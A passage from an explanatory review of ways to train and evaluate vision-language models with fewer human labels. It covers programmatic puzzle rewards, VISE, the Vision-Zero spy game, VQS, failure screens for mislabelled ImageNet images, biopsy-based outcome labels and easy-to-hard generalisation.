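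Wen and colleagues accept that people must stay involved. They suggest that people write down the principles an assistant should follow, use ICM to label which replies follow them, and then check that the model has understood the principles as intended.

Choosing between coherent sets may take far fewer labels than ordinary training. A single reliable comparison would distinguish a person who likes short descriptions from one who likes long ones. Identifying the right pattern of preference among 1,000 equally likely ones would take about ten yes/no judgments if each halved the remaining possibilities, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But the developer would have to know which patterns were possible and find examples that distinguish them.

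## Can answers be checked without a person?

A program can check a model's answer without a person if the correct answer follows from how the developer made the question. For example, if a program rotates a photograph by 90 degrees and the model has to give the angle, the correct answer is 90. Majority-vote training can reward a model for repeating a mistake, but this check never rewards a wrong answer. It also still works if the model becomes better than people at the task, because it doesn't depend on an annotator's judgment.

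Training of this kind has raised the scores of openly available models by a few percentage points. But several of the methods still rely partly on the model's own reading of the image to check answers, and none has been shown to work for checking a diagnosis or a judgment about what people want.

### Puzzles made from photographs

*PuzzleCraft* (Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues, 2025) uses three puzzles that a program can make from any photograph. In the jigsaw, the program shuffles pieces of the photograph and the model predicts where each belongs. Its reward is the share it places correctly. In the rotation puzzle, the model picks the angle of rotation from a fixed list. In PatchFit, it picks which of several similar patches fills a hole in the photograph.

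The researchers also gave some puzzles more weight in training than others:

weight = 4 × d × (1 − d) × √diversity

Here d is the model's average reward over eight attempts, and diversity runs from 0, when all attempts give the same answer, to 1, when they spread evenly over the options. If a puzzle has six options and one attempt in eight is right, the weight is 0.20 when the other seven all choose the same wrong option and 0.43 when they spread over all five wrong options. This weighting improved results on other tests, but it gives less weight to mistakes the model keeps repeating, which are the ones for which a known answer is most useful.

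The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL-7B did on each puzzle, and on nine standard image tests, after different kinds of training:

| Training | Jigsaw | PatchFit | Rotation | Nine image tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 21.2% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| Jigsaw | 36.7% | 21.7% | 33.9% | 67.8% |
| PatchFit | 17.9% | 62.6% | 51.8% | 64.8% |
| Rotation | 25.6% | 20.9% | 70.8% | 67.2% |
| All three | 36.8% | 48.6% | 83.2% | 67.0% |

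Skill on one puzzle does not carry over to the others. Jigsaw training made the model much worse at judging rotations. PatchFit training nearly tripled the model's score on that puzzle but did not improve its scores on the image tests, so a developer can't tell from rising puzzle scores whether the model is becoming more useful. The earlier *Jigsaw-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found that the benefit of puzzle training for other visual tasks depended on puzzle size, question type and the training images.

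Much of the gain on the image tests also depends on how the researchers asked the questions. On six of the nine tests, the untrained model scored 72.9% when told to reason in writing first and 74.9% when it answered directly. The jigsaw-trained model scored 75.7% with written reasoning and 75.2% without. Training therefore mostly made up for the accuracy the untrained model lost when told to reason first, and the trained model's best score is only 0.8 points above the untrained model's best.

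Checking the final answer doesn't check the reasoning. When Jeddi and colleagues trained a model on jigsaws without their additions, its puzzle score kept rising late in training, but its written reasoning supported its final answer less often.

### When only the change is known

A program can also use a known change to an image when it does not know the right answer. Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026), in *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*, do this in a method called VISE:

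1. The model looks at an unlabelled photograph, describes a prominent object and draws a box around it.
2. A program flips, crops or slightly rotates, resizes and shifts the photograph, then calculates where the box should now be.
3. The model draws a new box on the changed photograph and earns more the better it matches the calculated one.
4. The program blurs the inside of the first box. The model earns a further reward only if it judges the object visible in the original photograph and not in the blurred version.

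The reward for the box is (GIoU + 1)/2. GIoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, minus the fraction of the smallest enclosing box that neither covers. If two boxes of equal size are offset horizontally by half their width, GIoU is 1/3 and the reward is 2/3.

Nobody checks the model's first box or description. A model that calls a heron an egret can still earn the full reward if it draws a box around the bird, moves the box correctly when the photograph flips, and reports that the egret has gone when the program blurs it. VISE therefore teaches a model to make its answers depend on the image, but it can't teach the model to tell a heron from an egret.

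That dependence is still useful, because models often describe what a scene usually contains rather than what is in the picture. Training Qwen3-VL-2B on 4,000 photographs reduced the share of objects mentioned in its captions that were not in the picture from 13.2% to 8.2%. Its score on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote, rose from 21.5 to 38.4. The blurring reward alone raised the score by 14.0 points, and the box reward alone raised it by 4.8. In a control run with random rewards, the score stayed close to the original.

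For the 8B model, CIDEr also rose, from 29.0 to 38.5, but the share of invented objects fell only from 11.2% to 10.8%. Some of the CIDEr gain may therefore come from captions that are closer to human ones in length or style, rather than from more accurate descriptions.

Venkatraman and colleagues report that VISE raised scores on all twelve of their question-answering tests. But in a later comparison by Heakl and colleagues, it lowered scores on two other tests at every model size. On LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning with images, the 4B model lost 2.1 points.

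### A game with a known spy

*Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its answers from the rules of a party game. Four copies of a model, the civilians, see the same picture, and a fifth, the spy, sees a blank one. Over two rounds, each player gives a clue about the picture, and the spy has to bluff using what the others have said. The civilians then vote on who the spy is. A correct vote earns 1, a wrong vote −1, and an admission of uncertainty −0.5.

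The program knows who received the blank picture, so it can score every vote correctly. It has no such answer for the clues, and rewards them according to the votes:

spy's reward = −0.1 × (votes for the spy − average votes per civilian)

The civilians equally split the negative of the spy's score. Each civilian then loses 0.1 for every vote it received above the civilians' average, or gains 0.1 for every vote below it. If three civilians vote for the spy and one votes for another civilian, the spy gets −0.275, the suspected civilian gets about −0.006, and the other three get about 0.094 each.

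The reward for clues therefore depends on the judgments of copies of the same model. If three civilians mistake a heron for an egret, the fourth looks like the spy when it gives the correct clue, "heron", and it loses reward.

Training alternates between writing clues and voting. When the civilians identify the spy at least 90% of the time and are rarely uncertain, training switches to clues, which makes the game harder. It switches back when at least 40% of the votes miss the spy or when half are "don't know". On LogicVista, alternating scored 2 points higher than training on clues alone and 1 point higher than training on votes alone. Wang and colleagues explain that players who vote badly give the clue-writers little to learn from.

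After training on the game with 2,000 computer-generated scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on six tests of mathematics and reasoning rose from 41.1% to 44.3%, although the game contains no mathematics. But when Jeddi and colleagues tested the Vision-Zero model with written reasoning, it averaged 63.5%, below the 64.9% of the model it started from. With direct answers on six of those tests, the two models scored almost the same. Jeddi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the disagreement makes it doubtful that skill at the game carries over reliably to other tasks.

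### Computing the answer from a record of the image

Puzzles and games don't directly teach a model to answer ordinary questions about an image. Generating the image too is one way to get such questions with known answers. CLEVR, a 2017 data set, contains scenes that a computer drew from a list of objects, so a program can count the red cubes by reading the list. Photographs don't come with a list, so VQS, the method of Heakl and colleagues, has the model write one.

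In their example, a photograph shows one mug. When the model answers a question about the number of mugs five times, three of its answers say 2, so a majority vote would reward the wrong answer. VQS proceeds differently:

1. The model turns the photograph into a structured record of objects, with their names, attributes, positions and relations. For a chart, the record holds the printed values, and for a diagram, the labelled parts and arrows.
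2. A fixed program picks the mugs out of the record, counts them, and writes a question with the answer 1. The model rewords the question, but the answer stays the same.
3. The model looks at the image again and says yes or no to each fact that the program used. A single "no" removes the question.
4. The model tries the question four times without the image. If more than half of these guesses are right, the question goes, because it doesn't require looking.
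5. A second copy of the model, the solver, tries the question eight times with the image. The question stays only if the solver gets it right sometimes but not always.
6. The solver trains on the remaining questions with GRPO. It earns 0.9 for matching the computed answer and 0.1 for using the right format.

The parser, the copy that writes the records, trains first. It writes four records of each image, and the yes/no check scores every claim in them. In the mug example, one record passes all eight checks. Another wrongly describes the mug as blue and places it on the wrong side of a book, so it passes six. The parser trains on the highest-scoring record if its score is clearly above the average of the four and it contains at least four claims.

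This raised the share of correct claims in the parser's records from 80.8% to 87.6% in a manual check. Without it, 13.2% of the computed answers were wrong, and training on them lowered the 2B solver's average score from 59.2% to 58.0%. Models have improved when trained on majority-vote labels with far more errors, so the parser's errors may have followed a pattern that the solver could learn.

### Better labels, modest gains

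When Heakl and colleagues had people check the labels from majority voting and a model judge, they included VQS's answers to the same 500 questions. The last two columns are calculated from their percentages:

| Source of answers | Questions kept | Correct, of those kept | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQS | 76.0% | 94.4% | 359 | 21 |
| Model judge | 90.8% | 82.2% | 373 | 81 |
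| Majority vote | 92.0% | 76.4% | 351 | 109 |

VQS discards more questions than a majority vote but ends up with slightly more right answers and a fifth as many wrong ones. Its advantage could be smaller on questions that don't fit its templates.

The researchers then trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL and averaged the scores on ten tests. The strongest earlier method was VISE at every size:

| Model | Before | After VQS | Gain from VQS | Gain from VISE |
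|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 59.22% | 62.40% | 3.18 points | 1.01 points |
| 4B | 66.70% | 69.01% | 2.32 points | 1.04 points |
| 8B | 68.81% | 71.24% | 2.43 points | 0.66 points |

For seven of the ten tests, the scores of the original models and the earlier methods match Venkatraman and colleagues' published scores to two decimal places. Heakl and colleagues probably reused those scores, so small differences in how the two teams ran the tests could account for part of the gap. Both teams used the same testing software, so a large effect is less likely. VQS also improved three models from other families by 1.5 to 1.8 points.

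The gains came mostly from questions that combine several facts. On the generated questions, the solver improved by 7.4 points at subtracting one chart value from another and by 5.8 points at following arrows in diagrams. It improved by only 0.4 points at naming an attribute of an object and got slightly worse at saying whether an object was present. At the 4B size, two of the ten tests, MMMU and ScienceQA, account for about two thirds of the gain. VQS therefore seems to improve models' reasoning about images more than their perception.

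Repeating the process with new questions about the same images raised the 2B model's gain to 3.41 points after a second round and 3.84 after a third. Some models that trained on their own majority votes eventually collapsed. The 2B model had not, but three rounds may be too few to rule out a later collapse.

### What the checks miss

The program's arithmetic is reliable, but its inputs come from the model. If the parser mistakes a bowl for a mug, checking the image again with the same model may confirm the mistake.

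Heakl and colleagues tested the checker by changing a number or a label in 247 claims. It rejected 244 of them, but the parser's own mistakes are harder to catch because this model rates them as plausible. The checker accepted 94.4% of the parser's own claims, although the check by hand found at most 87.6% of such claims correct. If the two samples are comparable, the checker accepted more than half of the parser's wrong claims. Most computed answers are still right, probably because each one depends on only a few claims.

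The risk of accepting a false claim varies with the kind of fact. Four other models graded the claims that the checker had accepted. At least two of the four rejected 26.7% of the claims about arrows in diagrams and 8.3% of those about chart values, but none of the claims that an object was present. The other models can be wrong too, so these figures show where errors are likely but don't measure how common they are.

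A small model from another family was a weaker checker and was no more independent, and the researchers conclude that an independent check needs a larger model. A developer whose model is already the best available has no larger model to use.

The checker can also miss errors caused by what the parser leaves out, because it checks only the facts that a program used. If the parser records one of two mugs, the fact about that mug passes but the count is wrong. One chart ran to 2030, but the parser's record stopped at 2023, and the program added up the three highest values in the record. The checker removed the question because the parser had misread three of the values. If the parser had read them correctly, every fact would have passed, but the sum would still have been wrong because the chart's highest value was in 2030.

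VQS also covers only questions that fit one of its 70 groups of handwritten templates, and its record of a photograph holds at most ten objects. A program therefore can't use that record to count a flock of thirty birds, though models need better labels for counting. Drawn images would be safer for counting, since the program that draws the birds sets their number. The puzzle results suggest that a developer should then test whether the skill carries over to real photographs.

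### Diagnosis, description and judgments of value

None of these studies trained a model to diagnose disease from scans. A program can rotate a scan by a known angle, but the angle doesn't show whether a shadow is a tumour. A program could also compute a measurement from a record of the scan, such as the width of the heart as a share of the width of the chest. That would help with diagnoses that follow from a rule doctors already know. For other diagnoses, the record would have to include the diagnosis itself, such as "tumour", and the model that wrote the record would be confirming its own answer.

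Another option is to insert an artificial tumour into a healthy scan, so that its presence and position are known. The model might then learn to spot traces of the editing instead of tumours, and the artificial tumours would vary only in ways the developer knows real ones do. Checking for either problem would require some scans with confirmed diagnoses.

Open-ended descriptions can be partly checked without a person. VISE made the small model's captions depend more on the image without anyone writing a correct caption, and a checker like the one in VQS could test a description one claim at a time. But a description can pass every check and still leave out what matters most, such as a child standing behind a reversing car. If a developer rewards only the share of claims that pass, the model's safest strategy is to make only a few obvious claims, so someone still has to decide what a good description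 must include.

Judgments of value are even harder to check without a person because no known change to an image has a known effect on the right answer. A program that blurs a face in a news photograph can record that the face is no longer visible, but not whether publishing the original would have invaded someone's privacy. People could write a rule, such as "never publish a recognisable child", and a program could then check whether a model follows it, but the rule itself would still need to reflect what people want.

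## What must people still supply?

People can supply far fewer training labels than they do now, but they still have to decide what the model should do and provide a trusted way to test it. The test can use evidence other than an annotator's opinion, such as a biopsy of a suspicious mole. A biopsy is more reliable than a glance at a photograph, but it is slow, costly and available only for moles that a doctor chose to remove. People also influence models that train without labels by taking the photographs, writing the captions and choosing which images to keep.

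### Supervision in unlabelled images

*Position* argues that training without labels can still involve human supervision, through the choice of images and the training objective.

Photographers make the first choice about images when they put the thing they care about in the middle of the frame. A web search for "tiger" returns mostly tigers in standard poses, and a search for "cup" returns many cups with the handle on the right. People who build data sets then choose again. ImageNet's builders collected photographs to fit a list of categories, so a model that never sees the labels still learns from images that people picked to show one main object.

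The training objective also depends on human judgments. Contrastive training, a common label-free method, treats two altered copies of a photograph as the same and two different photographs as different. People have to decide which alterations are harmless. A flipped photograph of a heron still shows a heron, but flipping a road sign can reverse its meaning. In a scan or a microscope image, the two copies may have no main object in common.

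*Position* reports that models from the DINO family scored worse on ImageNet when their training data grew to include more photographs without a central object. It attributes the drop to a mismatch between those photographs and the training objective. But ImageNet's test images mostly show a central object, so part of the drop may come from training on images that looked less like them.

Burns and colleagues found evidence for weak-to-strong generalisation using DINO students, which had learned from photographs without labels or captions. This suggested that a weak supervisor can draw out knowledge that people never supplied. The evidence is weaker because the photographs came from ImageNet, and people had chosen them to fit ImageNet's categories.

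Captions are a more direct form of supervision, but they record some details much more often than others. A person who photographs geese will write "a flock of geese" far more often than "thirty-one geese". This may be one reason label-free methods were so much better at getting models to name objects than to count them. The argument also applies to hand-written templates, which *Position* does not discuss. VQS computes its answers with a program, but people wrote the templates that determine which questions it can include.

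The paper reports a manual check of all 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, from 2020 to 2025, to see how common hidden supervision is. A growing share relied on a model that someone else had already trained, most often one from a few families such as DINO and CLIP. Two methods built on CLIP may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The audit counts which papers depend on such models but does not measure how much of the methods' performance comes from human choices.

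All machine learning involves human choices, since someone has to build the camera and pick the objective, so one could argue that the distinction is only about words. *Position* accepts that learning without assumptions is impossible, but argues that researchers should state their assumptions so that others can tell why a method works and when it might fail.

A method that uses no labels can still depend on human choices, such as how people frame and caption photographs. The web holds many well-framed, captioned photographs of herons but very few images from a new kind of scanner, so a label-free method that works on herons could fail on those scans. Some useful structure doesn't depend on human judgment, such as the geometry that links two views of the same room, and it remains available where people are poor judges.

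### Why test labels are the hardest to remove

Training can still work with many wrong labels if the errors are scattered enough to cancel out. But a test of whether training worked can't use the model's own labels, because the score would only measure whether the model agrees with itself.

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own experiments. They scored every method against gold labels, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability. They also used gold labels to set up some of the supposedly unsupervised methods. A probe trained without labels can separate statements into two groups but doesn't show which group is true, so the researchers picked the interpretation that scored better against the labels. They chose which layer of the model to examine based on performance on a labelled data set.

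Choosing between the two readings takes very few labels. If a probe separates true from false statements with 80% accuracy, a developer with five reliable labels will identify the right reading 94% of the time. With no labels, the developer might pick the wrong one and get a classifier that is right only 20% of the time. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

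A developer can also use fewer labels when comparing two models. Suppose an old model and a new one answer 1,000 yes/no questions about images and disagree on 60. An expert needs to judge only those 60, because the models score the same on the other 940. If the new model is right on 40 of the 60, it is two percentage points more accurate overall, and a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if the models were equally good.

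Comparing two models' answers doesn't tell the developer how accurate either model is. Both could be wrong on 300 of the questions they agree on. To measure accuracy, the developer needs reliable labels on a random sample. With about 400 labels, far fewer than most training sets contain, the developer could estimate the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time to within three percentage points.

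### Truth from outcomes and instruments

Some questions about images have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the picture:

| Source of truth | Question it settles | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Is this mole malignant? | Minor surgery and a pathologist | Moles that nobody removed |
| Follow-up | Does this lung nodule turn out to be cancer? | Often years of repeat visits | Patients who stop coming |
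| Recorded coordinates | Where was the camera? | A device that saves its location | Photographs with no saved location |
| Physical measurement | How much does this fish weigh? | Someone with a scale | Fish that nobody caught |

Records of this kind can overrule every annotator, as the origin of the photograph did for ImageNet's "Saharan horned viper".

*Using a Large Language Model for Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System* (Su, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 with radiologists on data from 671 women with breast nodules, using pathology as the standard. The study assessed ultrasound reports rather than images alone. The comparison therefore partly reflects how well the reports described the nodules, and is better evidence about interpreting findings than about seeing them.

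*Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model* (Mijares, Jairath and colleagues, 2025) tested a dermatology model called DermFlow and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 68 pigmented skin lesions with biopsy results. DermFlow received the patients' histories as well as the images, while Claude received only the images, so a difference between their scores would not show which model reads images better.

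That study also shows how much work and time outcome labels can take. For each of the 68 lesions, someone had to cut out tissue and a laboratory had to examine it, and the patients' visits spanned 28 months. With 68 lesions, the margin of error on an accuracy score can be up to 12 percentage points either way.

The most serious problem is selection, because doctors mostly biopsy moles that look suspicious. Suppose 1,000 patients each have one mole, and 20 of the moles are melanomas. Doctors remove 100 moles, including 16 of the melanomas. A model recognises 18 of the 20 melanomas, including all four that the doctors missed.

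On the biopsied moles, the doctors appear to catch every melanoma because they sent all 16 of these for biopsy, while the model recognises only 14, or 88%. Among all the patients, however, the model finds 18 melanomas and the doctors find 16. A test that uses only biopsied moles can't show that a model catches cancers that doctors overlook. Similarly, a benchmark that keeps only the questions people got right can't show that a model beats people.

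The bias can also favour the model. If a study compares written diagnoses instead of decisions to operate, doctors may do worse than in everyday practice, because the biopsied moles are probably harder to diagnose than average.

Following all 1,000 patients for several years would reveal most of the missed melanomas, but would cost much more. The National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study, did follow its participants and record who developed lung cancer. Zhuang, Tabatabaei and colleagues used 938 of its scans to build a model that predicts which nodules are malignant (*Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction*, 2025). Although the trial had recorded outcomes, they also used radiologists' descriptions of the nodules to guide the training.

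The delay is less of a problem when testing a new model, because researchers can reuse old images with known outcomes. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, ran 5,248 evaluations of ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on an existing set of 656 photographs with biopsy results, and found Gemini more accurate. But a developer can't reuse old images for a new disease or a new type of scanner, and a public set may have been in a model's training data.

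A biopsy result is also partly a judgment, since a pathologist has to interpret the tissue. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enabled Multimodal Large Language Model for Histopathologic Grading* (Mijares, Gan and colleagues, 2026), an AI system agreed strongly with a skin pathologist on the grade of squamous cell cancers, but hardly more than chance on the grade of moles. The system may be bad at grading moles, but pathologists also disagree with each other, so comparing the system with one of them can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the system's errors. Later events, such as whether a cancer spreads, are a firmer standard but take longer to observe.

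*Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, a systematic review by Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026), found that physicians were more accurate with a model's help than without it. The evidence on models working alone was conflicting.

### Letting failures choose what people recheck

When outcomes are unavailable, people can at least check the labels most likely to be wrong. A failure screen selects images on which models disagree with the stored label. Benchmark builders use these screens to find hard images, but the screens also select mislabeled ones, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* measures how many.

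The study ran screens on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two groups of researchers had independently relabelled. The main screens used 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. By the newer relabelling, the one by Volkov and colleagues, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong after setting aside the images its annotators were unsure about. The last two columns below come from combining the study's counts:

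| Images flagged | Number | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels found | Error rate after fixing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard classifier fails | About 11,500 | 28% | 59% | 4.6% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 5,735 | 42% | About 43% | About 6.3% |
| All 66 fail | 1,892 | 61% | 21% | 8.8% |

In the strictest screen, wrong labels are 5.5 times as common as in the whole set. A reviewer finds an error in about every second image, compared with every ninth in a random sample. But the screen covers less than 4% of the images, so it finds only

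3.75% × 5.5 ≈ 21%

of the errors. A developer who corrected every flagged label and then declared the data clean would still have 8.8% of the labels wrong.

The strictest screen misses an error if any of the 66 classifiers repeats it. It is weakest on systematic errors because all 66 were trained on ImageNet's labels. If those labels often misidentify sidewinders as horned vipers, some classifiers will make the same mistake, and the wrong label will pass. Failure screens therefore catch unusual errors well but often miss the shared errors that do most harm in training.

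Using models that never saw those training labels could help. A developer should also have people recheck a random sample of the images the screen did not flag, since nothing else would show how many errors the screen missed.

The number of label errors also depends on who relabels the images. The two groups disagreed about whether the original label was right on 14% of the images. Both groups rejected only 31% of the labels that at least one group considered wrong. Wrong labels were concentrated in the strict screens whichever group judged them, so the main finding holds, but the exact percentages are less certain.

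People can't leave the rechecking entirely to models. In the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged labels, and a label counted as wrong only if both rejected it. On a sample from ImageNet-A, a set of images that had fooled an earlier classifier, a human annotator identified 14 wrong labels, and the two models jointly caught one. On the other images checked by both the models and the annotator, the models caught about two thirds of the wrong labels. The annotator also missed four of 14 known errors in a separate check.

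Rechecking labels makes a difficult test more meaningful. Of the 5,735 images that at least 50 classifiers got wrong, both relabellings confirmed 444 as showing only the labelled object. A separate group of 36 classifiers got an average of 78% of the 5,735 wrong, but only 56% of the 444. The confirmed images were therefore still hard, but less so than the full set.

The one test with vision-language models used questions about photographs, each answered by ten people. The study called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten had given it. Overall, 19% of the official answers were disputed, compared with 66% on the questions where all six models failed. These questions may have no single right answer, so they might need rewriting rather than another annotator.

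### Labelling only what people can judge

In easy-to-hard training, people label only the examples they can judge reliably, in the hope that the model will apply what it learns to harder ones. An ornithologist could label sharp photographs of herons and egrets and leave out the distant, blurred ones. These labels are nearly all correct, unlike those from a weak supervisor.

A model may learn a rule that works on easy examples but fails on hard ones. If doctors label only the melanomas they are sure about, most of these may be large and dark. A model could learn to recognize melanomas by size and darkness, classify most of the labeled ones correctly, and still miss small, pale ones.

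Early results with language models were encouraging. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that year that training only on easy tasks could beat training on both easy and hard tasks.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, were less optimistic. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six text benchmarks from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each. Their method comes from school testing and gives every model an ability and every question a difficulty, so that

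probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question that matches its ability and a 12% chance if the question is two units harder. Each benchmark was split into ten levels of difficulty, and models were trained on one level and tested on the other nine.

The models usually improved most on difficulty levels close to the one they had trained on. On a set of college-level questions, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions but not with the harder half. On levels further from the training level, some models did worse than before training. The pattern was broadly the same for all seven models, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

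These results don't refute the earlier ones, partly because the studies measured difficulty differently. The earlier work relied largely on human measures, such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that these hardly matched difficulty for models. They consider this a weakness of the earlier studies. But a developer with limited human labels needs to know what happens when people label questions that people find easy. If many of those questions are hard for models, as counting questions are, the labels may cover a wider range of model difficulty than "easy" suggests.

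The new experiments also used little training data. A tenth of the smallest benchmark is about 76 questions, and a tenth of the science benchmark is 117. Training made almost no difference on the science questions at any level, so they are weak evidence about whether skills transfer. The college-level set, with about 1,200 questions per level, is better evidence. Kordi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that easy labels are enough, especially when the gap in difficulty is large, but they do not rule out success with more data or a different kind of training.

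Neither they nor the two earlier studies they cite tested images. In *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning*, Park, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) did, using computer-generated tasks that involved reading tables, finding routes on grids and completing visual analogies. Each task had a simple version, a hard version and an equivalent in text. Training on the simple version could improve performance on the hard one. Learning to convert the image to text explicitly was important because it let the model use reasoning skills it had learned from text. After training, the model no longer needed to write out the conversion.

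This is encouraging for images that words can capture, such as a table. It is less relevant to tangled loops of rope or a faint shadow on a scan, where the hard part is seeing what is there. A program also generated the hard tasks, so their answers were known. With real scans, a developer would need some hard cases with confirmed diagnoses to check whether the training had transferred.

### Deciding what the model should do

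People can cut back most on training labels, particularly for tasks where the model already has the knowledge or a program can compute the answer. Test labels can shrink to a few hundred well-chosen ones, and biopsy results or instrument readings can sometimes replace an annotator's labels. But people still have to collect those results and make sure they cover the cases the model will be used on. For photographs and captions, variety matters more than quantity, since a model can't learn much about things nobody has recorded.

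People must still decide what counts as a good result, because measurement alone can't determine it. Suppose two models each screen 1,000 patients for melanoma. The first misses two cancers and causes 100 unnecessary biopsies, while the second misses four cancers and causes 20. The second model is more accurate, with 24 errors to the first one's 102, but most patients would probably care more about the two additional cancers it misses.

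The first model misses two fewer cancers but leads to 80 more biopsies, so it is better if missing a cancer is worse than 40 unnecessary biopsies. People can use pathology results to count each kind of mistake, but they must still decide how to weigh them. Bhagwat and colleagues made such a decision when they counted separately the cases in which a model's top three diagnoses omitted a confirmed cancer.

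These decisions can take very little labour. A hospital could decide once how many needless biopsies it would accept to avoid one missed cancer, then apply that number to a million scans. But if a model proposes the number, it is only predicting what people would choose, and someone has to confirm it. Patients, doctors and the insurer who pays for the biopsies may also disagree, in which case someone has to decide whose answer the model should follow.
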